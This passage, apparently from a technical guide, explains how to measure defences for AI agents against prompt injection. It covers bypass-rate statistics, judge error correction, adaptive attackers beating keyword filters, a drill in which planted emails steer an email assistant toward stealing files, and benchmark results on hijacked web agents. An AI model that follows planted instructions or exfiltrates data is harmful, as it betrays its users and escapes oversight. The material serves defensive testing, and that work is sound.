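NVIDIA's *garak* scanner runs ready-made attacks and uses detectors to decide which worked. AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, lists version 0.14.0, from February 2026, as the latest. In April 2026, Schneider described DeepTeam as covering more than 50 vulnerability types and more than 20 attack methods. One of those methods tries to redirect an agent's goal, which the classifier is supposed to detect.

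Whichever of these tools the team uses, the tester still has to connect it to the right interface, add the harmless inputs and write a success rule that fits the team's claim about its control.

### How many attempts are enough

A measured bypass rate of 15% could mean that 6 of 40 plans got past the classifier or that 45 of 300 did, but the larger test gives the team a much more precise estimate.

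A confidence interval shows the difference. The exact 95% interval for a proportion contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. It excludes any rate at which a count at least as high as the one observed, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. For 6 in 40, the interval runs from about 6% to 30%. For 45 in 300, it runs from about 11% to just under 20%. The team's limit is 20%, so the smaller test leaves the claim unresolved and the larger one narrowly supports it.

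If the limit were 15%, one of Schneider's sample thresholds, both tests would fall short. To pass with 300 attempts, a control could let through at most 32 plans, a measured rate of about 11%, because the upper end of the interval also has to be within the limit.

To halve the width of the confidence interval, a tester needs roughly four times as many attempts. Estimating a bypass rate near 15% to within five percentage points takes about 200 attempts, and estimating it to within two points takes about 1,200. Schneider thinks 30 to 50 attempts are enough for a rough estimate at a low-impact node, but warns against a universal rule such as "300 probes", because the right number depends on the bypass rate and the confidence the team wants.

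Sometimes nothing gets through at all. The measured rate is then zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true bypass rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate still compatible with the result at confidence level c, the tester sets this chance equal to 1 − c and solves for p:

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

Srivastava gives the number of clean trials needed at 95% confidence:

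| Clean trials | True bypass rate is below |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When no trial produces a bypass, 3 divided by the number of trials approximates the one-sided 95% upper bound on the bypass rate. The same formula applies to false alarms on harmless inputs. To show that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 2% of legitimate plans, the team needs about 150 of them without a false alarm, or a larger set with a few. After 60 clean trials, the one-sided bound is 4.9% and the upper end of the two-sided interval is 6.0%, so the record should state which one the team used.

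The risk from a given bypass rate also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If tries are independent, a 15% bypass rate gives an attacker about an 80% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 95% chance in 19. Even a 1% bypass rate gives a 95% chance over 300 tries.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published attack success rates measure different things. One study counts single tries, while another counts an attack as successful if any of several tries works, which raises the rate. They liken comparing these rates to comparing a new medical treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026), on attacks that make chatbots break their rules, describes a measure that counts an attack as successful only if it keeps working when repeated. Under this measure,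 the reported rate can fall sharply as the number of repeats rises from one to ten. To interpret a figure such as 15%, readers need to know how many tries each attack had and how many had to succeed.

### Variants of one attack

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Attack tools can easily violate that assumption by turning one idea into hundreds of rewordings within seconds.

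Suppose the 300 plans are really 30 plans, each reworded ten times. If the classifier misses one version because it accepts the excuse about checking the summary, it will probably miss most of the other nine too. Survey statisticians correct for this correlation with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of versions per plan and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten versions and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the 300 attempts carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. The interval around 15% widens from 11–20% to roughly 7–27%.

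In their chip study, Xiao and colleagues scheduled 1,860 requests over 31 design tasks and decided in advance to treat the task as the unit of analysis, which gave them a sample of 31. For the classifier, the tester should collect as many separate ideas as possible and add only a few rewordings of each. In the approval test, the unit is the reviewer. If six employees each see 50 hijacked messages, the team gets 300 decisions but a sample of only six, because each person's decisions reflect the same habits.

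The same problem affects the attacker's 80% chance over ten tries. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same plan, resubmitting a blocked plan ten times achieves nothing, and ten close variants may all fail together. But an attacker who finds one plan that works can reuse it repeatedly.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to a chatbot while varying its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The average success rate for a single try barely changed over most of the range, but the success rates of individual requests became far more spread out. So the average alone doesn't show how much an attacker gains by trying again.

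### When the judge is wrong

The test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether each attempt succeeded. For the mail allowlist, the oracle can be the server's log, which shows whether the message left. Attempts against the classifier are harder to judge because someone has to read each plan and decide whether it goes beyond the task. Testers often give this job to another language model, which makes mistakes.

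Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 responses. They then scored the same responses with two judges, garak's own detectors, which mostly look for fixed words or patterns, and a language model with general instructions. The judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those. A word-matching detector can, for example, mistake a refusal for a successful attack.

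A third model served as the reference. In the 22 disputed categories, garak's detectors matched it 72% of the time and the language model matched it 89% of the time, although the detectors did better in four categories. Changing the judge could raise or lower a reported success rate by as much as 33 percentage points. The reference itself matched the paper's first author's labels on 93% of a sample of 200. Even with an imperfect reference, the result is a good reason to read some of the responses behind a scanner's percentage before copying it onto an attack tree.

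Mechanical checks can also fail. In Yin's banking runs, AgentDojo's official checks missed 11 attacks in which the agent made or redirected payments as the attacker wanted. An independent reviewer confirmed all 11.

If the team knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the measured rate. It needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real bypasses that the judge recognises. Specificity is the share of stopped attacks that the judge correctly records as stopped. The judge's count of bypasses is then made up of real ones it recognised and stopped attacks it got wrong:

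observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reports a bypass rate of 15%. The true rate is 0.10 / 0.85, or about 11.8%. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would correctly flag 106 of the 118 real bypasses and wrongly flag 44 of the 882 stopped attacks, for a total of 150.

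The measured rate can also be too low. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99 gives the same 15%, the true rate is about 24%.

To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the team has people label a sample of the results without seeing the judge's verdicts, then compares the labels with the verdicts. The sample must contain enough real bypasses to give a stable estimate of sensitivity. In the 300-attempt test, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 would report 45 bypasses, about 32 of them real, and would miss three or four more among the other 255 plans. A person who checks 100 of those 255 will probably find one or two, and the estimate of sensitivity will depend heavily on whether it is one or two.

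*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) shows how much uncertainty a small sample adds. With 48 human-labelled results for each of two conditions, the corrected difference between them could lie anywhere from about −15 to +20 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction is also unstable when the judge is poor, because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which becomes very small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the divisor is 0.20, and every percentage point of error in the observed rate becomes five points in the corrected rate.

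A correction formula can't produce a useful estimate if the judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a production system whose automatic judge reported a defect rate of 0% while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The correction turned that 0% into an estimate of zero or below. A judge that raises false alarms can overstate the bypass rate. At a specificity of 0.95, it will report a rate of about 5% for a perfect control, so it can't confirm that a control meets a 1% limit unless people check every bypass it reports.

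For a test of 300 short plans, it is simplest for two people to label them all, which might take a day. The correction is more useful when there are tens of thousands of results.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Blocking every attack in a fixed set is weak evidence that a control works. The developers may have seen the set, or a similar one, and adjusted the control until it passed. A real attacker who gets blocked will change the attack. In 2025, researchers defeated most of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

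Yin argues that two defences with the same score can offer very different guarantees, depending on whether their decisions rest on the model's own judgement, a fixed rule about wording, a record of something that actually happened, or a mechanism that strictly limits what the agent can do. Yin predicts that a defence will fail where the basis for its decisions fails. For instance, an attacker can beat a wording rule by rewording the attack, or a defence based on the model's judgement by persuading the model.

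To test the idea, Yin built a simple agent on a DeepSeek model and gave it 20 legitimate tasks and 30 malicious scenarios, each with 12 versions of the attack. An attack counted only if it changed something real, such as an account balance or a file. Without any defence, a third of the attacks succeeded. In a separate series, an adaptive attacker learned why the defence had blocked each attack and had seven rounds to rewrite it.

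| Defence | How it decides | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Scenarios breached within seven adaptive rounds | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautionary instruction in the prompt | Model's judgement | 0% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Keyword filter | Rule about wording | 20% | 83% | 20 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate | The platform's record that the user confirmed the action | 0% | 0% | 20 of 20 |
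| Parameter sandbox | Limits on recipients, targets and values | 7% | 30% | 20 of 20 |

The keyword filter is the clearest example of how a fixed attack set can understate a control's bypass rate. It let through one in five attacks from the fixed set, which made it look moderately useful. With each rewrite, the attacker then found another way to avoid the filter's keywords, and by the seventh round had succeeded in five out of six scenarios.

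The two zeros are the reason for the paper's title. Under adaptive attack, the model behind the confirmation gate proposed the harmful action in 83% of cases, and the gate refused every time because the attacker couldn't forge the platform's record. The model with the cautionary instruction proposed the harmful action in 37% of cases, but usually left out details such as the recipient, so nothing happened. Yin thinks the second zero was luck, and that the defence could fail with another model or a cleverer attacker. He tried to break the instruction on its own and couldn't, so its weakness is still a prediction. He does have indirect evidence from combining the instruction with the keyword filter, which scored zero on his own tests but let through 1.9% of attacks in AgentDojo's banking tasks.

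Thirty scenarios with 12 versions each make 360 attempts, all without a failure. If the attempts were independent, the zero-failure bound would put the true failure rate below 1%. But versions of the same scenario may not be independent. If each scenario counts as one trial, there are only 30 trials, and the true failure rate could be as high as 9.5%. The argument for the confirmation gate therefore rests mostly on how the gate works, and the test count adds little evidence.

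Even the strongest kind of defence protects only what its designer included. The gate and the sandbox together cut the attack success rate in the banking tasks from 4.3% to 0.5%, and the attacks that still succeeded were password changes that the gate didn't cover. In AgentDojo's travel, workspace and Slack tasks, the pair made no clear difference. Yin built the defences, the attacks and the main test environment himself, so someone else needs to reproduce the figures.

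For the goal-lock classifier, an adaptive test could consist of 20 separate sessions. In each session, a person or an attack program gets 50 tries and sees the classifier's verdict after every try. The tester counts the sessions in which at least one plan gets through and notes how many tries that took. Each try within a session builds on the one before, so the tries aren't independent and the sample size is 20. This result should be reported beside the fixed-set rate but not averaged with it, because the fixed set measures how the classifier handles known attacks, while the sessions measure how long it holds out against an attacker who learns from its verdicts.

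### What a lab-validated label must state

The words "lab-validated" alone don't tell a reader whether the team tried 40 old attacks or spent a week trying to break the control. The label should point to a short record, such as this invented one for the goal-lock classifier:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Misses at most 20% of off-task plans and wrongly flags at most 2% of legitimate ones; the team set both limits before the test |
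| Attack families | Open change of goal: 2 of 75 passed. Split into steps: 9 of 75. Note to the classifier: 16 of 75. Disguised as part of the task: 18 of 75 |
| Attacker effort | Fixed set, one try per plan, no knowledge of the classifier's instructions; no adaptive test yet |
| Configuration | Exact versions of the classifier, its model, instructions and settings; the plans came from the assistant with nodes 1 and 2 switched off |
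| Count | 45 bypasses in 300 attempts, each based on a separate idea; 2 wrongful flags in 400 legitimate plans |
| Interval | Bypasses: 11% to 20%. Wrongful flags: 0.1% to 1.8%. Both are exact two-sided 95% intervals |
| Judging | Two people labelled every plan |
| Date | The day of the run and the name of the tester |

The classifier meets the claim's limit, which applies to all attack families combined. But an attacker who learns that disguised plans work best will send only those, and their bypass rate is 24%, with an interval from about 15% to 35%. The team could reasonably decide that each family should meet the limit separately and test again. Until the team has run the adaptive sessions, "lab-validated (fixed attacks only)" would be a more accurate label on the tree.

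For the allowlist, the list of boundary cases replaces the interval. The record includes each case and its result, the versions of the mail service and the allowlist, and the routes the tester didn't try. Seven well-chosen messages are better evidence than "0 bypasses in 3,000 attempts" if all 3,000 had the stranger's address in the "To" field.

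## End-to-end validation: testing the whole attack path

A control becomes "end-to-end validated" when it holds in a path-level drill. For the email assistant, this means sending the company an attack email and following it as far as it gets. The lab test of the goal-lock classifier began halfway along that path, so its 15% bypass rate depends on a guess about what would reach the classifier in real use.

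### What tests of single controls leave open

The classifier's bypass rate makes no difference on this path if the content scan stops every planted email before it reaches the classifier. If the scan stops only the clumsy ones, the classifier receives a harder mix of attacks than it did in the lab.

Earlier steps also alter what they pass on. The mail system may strip out formatting, and the retrieval step may split a long email and give the model only some of the pieces. An instruction that worked when a tester pasted it in whole may then fail. Splitting can also help an attack, since a filter that detects the complete instruction may miss it in two halves that each look harmless.

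Schneider says direct tests also don't resolve questions about memory, the order of tool calls, or timing. In his conference slides, he gives the example of a summary written by one user on Tuesday that becomes context for another user on Friday. An instruction that gets into such a summary remains after someone deletes the email it came from, and a test that starts with an empty memory won't find it.

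The tool-scope restriction at node 4 refuses file access while the task is an email summary, but it could fail if the task changes during the session. For example, the user might read the summary and then ask the assistant to find a contract. File access would then be legitimate while the planted text was still in the model's context, so the attack could continue even though the restriction would pass its lab test.

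The safeguard in the AI agent Manus failed because its alert arrived after the agent had run the attacker's code. The goal-lock classifier could fail the same way if developers let the assistant start calling tools before the classifier has finished checking the plan.

### A drill on the email assistant

The team builds a copy of the assistant with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and controls as the live system, and fills its mailbox with a realistic amount of invented mail. The copy must have no route to real systems. Someone has to confirm this by trying to connect, since several AI developers have wrongly believed their test environments were isolated.

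The files the attacker tries to steal are fake. Each contains a unique string so the team can recognise it in outgoing traffic, and the search should also cover common encodings of that string. The attacker's mailbox is a test inbox inside the copy, and it needs two addresses. One is not on the list of approved recipients, so a message to it tests the mail service's check. The other is on the list and represents a business partner whose account an attacker has taken over. A message to that address should reach the human reviewer.

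*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) attacks web agents on simulated websites. It resets the site before every run and checks that the harm the attacker wants isn't already present. Both precautions are worth copying in the email drill, because without them an old copy of the marked file in the test inbox would count as a theft.

The tester then sends the planted email from outside, and a colleague playing the user asks for a summary of the thread. A timestamped log records each text the assistant retrieves, each plan, each tool call with its arguments, and each control's decision. The user might receive an accurate summary while the assistant sends the files elsewhere, so Srivastava wants evaluators to examine the whole sequence of actions as well as the final reply.

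A run ends when the marked file reaches the test inbox, the assistant finishes its task, or the run reaches a time or step limit. A blocked action shouldn't end the run, because the assistant may try another route. If the assistant tries to contact anything outside the copy, the team stops the run immediately.

The table shows invented results for 200 runs, each with a differently written email.

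| Node and control | Runs that got this far | Control stopped the attack | Attack died for another reason | Attack went on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Content scan | 200 | 110 | 0 | 90 |
| 2. Provenance and trust filter | 90 | 36 | 14 (the search never retrieved the email) | 40 |
| 3. Goal-lock classifier | 40 | 12 | 20 (the model ignored the planted text) | 8 |
| 4. Tool-scope restriction | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
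| 5. Recipient list and human approval | 0 | – | – | – |

No run ended in theft, but in 34 runs the attack failed without any control stopping it. Of the 20 changed plans that reached the classifier, it missed eight, a bypass rate of 40% (95% confidence interval about 19% to 64%). Its lab bypass rate of 15% is below that interval. A likely reason is that the first two controls had already removed the easy attacks.

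Node 5 was not tested, because no attack reached it. Node 4 blocked the attack path, so this evidence does not justify labelling node 5 "end-to-end validated".

The team can get evidence about node 5 by starting further along the path. *ceLLMate* (2025), which proposes a sandbox for AI agents that operate a browser, describes the same difficulty. The available attacks rarely ran to completion, so they barely tested the sandbox. The researchers wrote 12 scripts that carry out the attacker's actions directly, as a fully hijacked agent would. For the email assistant, a script could submit a marked file to the mail service with the assistant's credentials. The team should record where such a run started, since it provides no evidence about the earlier nodes.

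### How failures combine

An attack gets through the whole path only if it gets past every node. Write B₁ for the event that it gets past the first node, B₂ for the second, and so on. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all of them happen:

P(B₁ and B₂ and B₃ …) = P(B₁) × P(B₂ | B₁) × P(B₃ | B₁ and B₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". P(B₂ | B₁) is the share of attacks that get past node 2 among those that have already got past node 1. The shares measured in the drill for the first three nodes are 90/200, 40/90 and 8/40, and their product is 8/200, or 4%.

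Separate lab tests measure each control's bypass rate on its own set of attacks. Multiplying those rates gives the bypass rate for the whole path only if the controls fail independently, meaning that one control missing an attack doesn't change the chance that the next will miss it.

Suppose the goal-lock classifier misses 15% of a set of attacks and human reviewers approve 20% of the same set. Considering only these two controls, if their failures are independent, both fail on 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of attacks. Without assuming independence, the two rates only show that the joint rate is between 0% and 15%. It is 0% if the classifier blocks every attack the reviewers would approve, and 15% if the reviewers approve every attack the classifier misses, in which case review adds no protection.

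Srivastava recommends using this range whenever nobody has demonstrated independence. The general formula, which goes back to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, is

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

where p and q are the two bypass rates. The upper limit holds because both controls can't fail more often than either fails alone. The lower limit rises above zero only when the rates are so high that some overlap is unavoidable. Two controls that miss 70% and 60% of attacks must both miss at least 30%.

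The width of the range matters a great deal if an attacker can retry. If the tries are independent, a 3% joint rate gives about a 26% chance of at least one success in ten tries, compared with 80% at a 15% rate.

With more than two controls, the upper limit on the whole path's bypass rate is still the lowest bypass rate of any single control, so a path with five mediocre filters may be no safer than one with only the best of them.

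The team can narrow the range with little effort by sending the same attacks to both controls and counting how many get past both. If the classifier misses 45 of 300 plans, the team turns those 45 into the approval requests they would cause and shows them to reviewers. The share the reviewers approve is the conditional rate in the chain rule.

Schneider warns that failures in agent systems are often correlated, because one family of attacks can defeat several controls. A mix of easy and hard attacks is enough to produce this correlation. Suppose half the attacks in the example are crude, and both controls catch all of them. The other half are well disguised, and the classifier misses 30% of those while the reviewers approve 40%. The overall miss rates are still 15% and 20%. Even if the two controls fail independently on the disguised attacks, 12% of those get past both. That is 6% of all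 attacks, twice the 3% predicted by multiplying the overall rates. If an attacker sends only disguised requests, 12% of all their requests get through.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of the independence assumption, though it comes from a different field. It tested whether versions fail independently in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The method promises very high reliability if the versions do fail independently.

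In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set wouldn't filter out the faults they had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

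Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed together. There were 1,255, including two in which eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

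One pair of programs failed together as often as their individual failure counts allowed, which is the upper Fréchet limit. Over the million cases, version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one, but version 20 failed on all 323 cases that defeated version 8.

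The programmers could have made the same mistakes without copying each other. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Several forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that different people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. The disguised attacks in the example above are likewise harder for both the classifier and the reviewer to catch.

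The experiment covered one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other applications. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, of making inaccurate statements about it. For the email assistant, it is enough to conclude that building controls separately doesn't establish that they fail independently.

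A team also can't always use testing to establish that controls fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption when failure rates are extremely low. If two controls each fail once in 10,000 attempts and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in 100 million attempts, and no team will run enough drills to check that rate.

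*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the old idea of writing many versions of a program, now that language models write them cheaply. A security team could similarly stack three classifiers built on language models and multiply their bypass rates to estimate how often an attack gets past all three. If the models learned from similar text, they probably share some blind spots, and the estimate will be too low.

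### Diverted agents and completed attacks

The attack in a drill can also fail for a reason unrelated to the controls. The assistant may follow the planted text and try to steal the files without succeeding.

Some benchmarks score an agent's first deviation separately from the completed attack, but AgentDojo does not. As *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes it, AgentDojo has 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, and an attack succeeds if the agent makes the malicious call. The user's task is scored separately because an agent can obey the attacker and still finish that task.

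*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) scores the stages of the attack itself. Its agents work on copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and the discussion site Reddit, where an attacker has planted instructions in an issue or post. The original suite has 168 tasks built from 21 attacker goals, such as making a private profile public. The intermediate score counts runs in which the agent turns to the attacker's task at any point, and the end-to-end score counts runs in which it completes that task. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but even the best agents often failed to complete the attacker's task, which the abstract calls "security by incompetence".

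Later work found further reasons why a WASP attack might fail. The standard user request is to comment "we are working on it" on an issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can post this comment without reading the text that contains the attack, so it changes the request to make the right comment depend on what the issue says. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) adds that an agent may appear to resist an instruction only because following it is too much work, so it includes an attack goal that requires a single click. If an agent doesn't click but completes longer tasks for its user, resistance is a better explanation than incompetence.

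The attacks used in a test may also be weak. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes a program that looks for places to plant instructions and revises the instructions after watching the agent. On goals shared with WASP, 20% of attacks using WASP's fixed wording ran to completion, compared with 86.7% of MUZZLE's adaptive attacks, with ten runs per application.

The *ANGLER* study covers newer models. Huang and colleagues built nine simulated websites with 326 malicious objectives and let an attack program learn from each run. They tested agents built on eight models, with 100 runs per site for each. In some attacks the planted content includes a button or link, and the researchers record separately whether the agent clicks it and whether the attacker's goal holds at the end. These are the results for attacks delivered through pop-up windows:

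| Model behind the agent | Clicked the planted button or link | Attack completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.2% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 63.1% | 37.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 45.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Qwen3-VL clicked slightly more often than GLM-5V-Turbo, but GLM-5V-Turbo completed almost five times as many attacks. Counting only completed attacks makes Qwen3-VL look quite safe, but doesn't show why it stopped after clicking. It might have noticed that it was off task, or it might have got lost. Getting lost is a serious possibility, because the eight agents finished only 61.9% of their ordinary tasks on average even without an attack.

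The two newest models, by contrast, rarely took the first step. That is better evidence of resistance to this kind of attack, but the resistance doesn't extend to every kind. When the attacker's text was part of the user's own instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 32.5% of attacks. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the paper gives two figures, 32.9% and 39.8%. An outsider who sends an email normally can't edit the user's request, but the attacker's text becomes part of the request if the user pastes the email into it.

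The large gaps between how often agents click and how often they complete the attack are a warning for the email assistant, because an agent's incompetence protects the system only until developers improve the agent. The drill should therefore record "changed its plan but failed to finish" as a separate result and not count it as evidence that a control worked.

The scoring rule needs adapting too. *ANGLER* counts an attack as complete only if its effect is still present when the run ends, so an agent that changes a setting and then changes it back isn't counted as compromised. This makes sense for a setting, but an email can't be unsent, so in the drill a single delivery to the test inbox counts as a successful attack, whatever the assistant does afterwards.

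### Measuring human approval

Approval is the last control on the email path, and a drill with one alert tester playing the reviewer shows very little about how well it works. One branch of an attack tree in Schneider's slides is a tired reviewer who approves everything. Srivastava would give human oversight no credit until someone has measured it at a realistic workload with seeded errors, which are known bad requests hidden in the reviewer's normal work.

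Suppose 12 reviewers each handle 40 outgoing messages a day. If one message in 100 is a seeded theft, each reviewer sees about two a week, and the team collects roughly 290 decisions in 12 weeks. It could finish in a week by making one message in eight a theft, but the reviewers would soon notice and start reading everything carefully. The result would describe their behaviour during an obvious test. (Seeded messages must go to the test inbox if a reviewer approves them.)

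The choice of seeds matters as much as their number. They should be requests that would follow from plans the goal-lock classifier missed, because crude thefts would make the reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers should also use the real approval screen. In Schneider's worked example, the screen shows the action but not the reasoning behind it, and he concludes that the approval step and the allowlist probably won't make up for the classifier's 15% miss rate.

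The approval rate for bad requests isn't the only figure to collect. Srivastava also wants to know:

- how often reviewers reject legitimate requests, since a reviewer who blocks everything is no more useful than a classifier that does
- how long they spend on each one, because very quick decisions combined with almost total approval suggest rubber-stamping
- whether they escalate a suspicious request before the harm occurs
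- whether they have the power to stop the action

Srivastava treats the claim that oversight works as refuted if the reviewer can't block or reverse the action, however good the reviewer is at spotting problems. An approval screen that appears after the mail service has sent the message would fail for this reason alone.

### Switching controls off

When an attack fails with a control in place, the control may not be what stopped it. The team can test this directly by repeating the drill with the control switched off and everything else unchanged, including the attacks, the mailbox and the model version.

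*Prismata* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection for web agents, shows how much such a comparison depends on the choice of attacks. On one set of WASP attacks, one of 21 succeeded without the defence and none with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Across the study's stronger attacks, the average success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, which is hard to explain without the defence. *Prismata* also reports how often the defence actively neutralised an attack, separately from how often the agent escaped compromise.

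Estimating how much a control helps requires as much caution as establishing that it helps at all. In Srivastava's invented example, 12 of 40 attacks succeed without a control and 1 of 80 succeeds with it, a 96% drop in the measured success rate. Srivastava's conservative estimate divides the upper end of the confidence interval with the control by the lower end of the interval without it, which gives 0.41. The data therefore support only the claim that the control cuts the attack success rate by at least 59%.

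Controls that back each other up need a comparison with both off as well. Imagine that the team disables the first three controls, so that plenty of attacks get through, and tests the tool-scope restriction together with the mail service's recipient check:

| Tool-scope restriction | Recipient check | Thefts in 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0 |
| Off | On | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 |
| Off | Off | 14 |

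If the team had switched off only one control at a time, both would have looked useless, because each stopped the attacks when the other was off. The last row shows that the attacks were dangerous and that either control was enough to stop them. If the last row had also been zero, the experiment would not have shown whether either control worked.

Schneider's slides suggest a similar-sounding method, in which the team switches off a control in the attack tree and recalculates the likelihood of every path. This helps the team decide what to test, but the new likelihoods are calculated only from rates the team has already entered. If those rates assume independence, the new likelihoods do too.

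### How far the result of a drill reaches

Drills are slow, so teams run few of them. In the *ANGLER* study, a single run took between about 64 and 300 seconds on average, depending on the model. Running 300 of them one after another would take between five and 25 hours, not counting the time to read the traces. Results vary even between large series of runs. When Huang and colleagues repeated their full test of Qwen3-VL three times, with 900 runs each time, the overall attack success rate was 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%.

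Each drill also covers only one route. The email drill doesn't test a poisoned internal document, which enters the path at node 2 and skips the content scan. Some routes may be missing from the tree altogether. MUZZLE reports attacks in which text planted in one web application made the agent cause damage in another. A team that drew a separate tree for each application would not have had that path to drill.

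The copy never exactly matches the live system, and differences in mailbox size and search method can affect the results. A planted email is much easier to retrieve from 50 messages than from 50,000. Schneider's slides cite PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time against a simple form of retrieval, with five planted documents among millions. More elaborate search methods weaken the attack but don't eliminate it. If the copy uses a simpler search than the live assistant, node 2 will look worse than it is. If the copy's mailbox has stricter permissions, node 4 may look better than it is.

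For node 4, a label that reflects these limits might read "end-to-end validated: email route, summary task only, 8 of 8 attempts stopped, copy with 20,000 invented messages". The next tester can see from "summary task only" that they should try the session in which the user goes on to ask for a contract.

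## Regression testing: repeating the tests on each new version

The results of the lab test and the drill each apply to one version of the email assistant. A control becomes "regression-tested" when the team repeats the tests on later versions and the control still passes. In software, a regression is a fault in something that worked before a change. A regression suite is the stored set of tests that developers rerun to find such faults.

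For ordinary software the procedure is simple. OWASP SAMM, a model for assessing how mature an organisation's software security is, recommends an automated regression test for every bug that developers fix, and suggests making those tests a condition for merging new code. The same procedure works unchanged for the recipient check at node 5. If a message once got out through the "Bcc" field, the team stores that message as a test, and any later version that sends it is faulty.

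The goal-lock classifier at node 3 doesn't fit, because it missed 45 of 300 plans in the lab and still met its limit. A single miss on a new version therefore doesn't show that the classifier got worse. If it runs on a language model, it may also block a plan in one run and pass the same plan in the next. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of Claude models, reports a similar case in which a database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed its infrastructure without notice, but ordinary randomness could also explain one failure.

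For a probabilistic control, the team has to check whether the bypass rate has risen by more than chance would explain and by more than the team will tolerate. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which tests to rerun, compares groups of related cases, called slices, because a single case is too noisy to show a regression and a total over all cases can hide one. The classifier's four attack families are a natural choice of slices.

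### Building a suite for the email assistant

The cases come from past failures, lab tests and drills. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes two stages: testers first explore freely for attacks that work, then turn a selection of them into reproducible tests. A first suite for the assistant might look like this:

| Stored case | Source | Where the tester sends it | Expected result |
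|---|---|---|---|
| Message with an unlisted "Bcc" address | Past failure | Mail service | Rejected |
| The other boundary messages | Lab test | Mail service | Same result as in the lab |
| File request during an email summary | Drill | Tool-scope restriction | Refused |
| 300 off-task plans in four families | Lab test | Goal-lock classifier | Misses rise by no more than the agreed margin |
| 400 legitimate plans | Lab test | Goal-lock classifier | At most 2% wrongly flagged |
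| The eight planted emails that got past the first three controls | Drill | Whole assistant, five runs each | No marked file reaches the test inbox |

The expected results describe what must happen, so the assistant can word its replies differently each time. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that industrial plants replay recorded faults on every model update and accept the new version if a separate checking program passes it, regardless of how closely the text resembles the old output.

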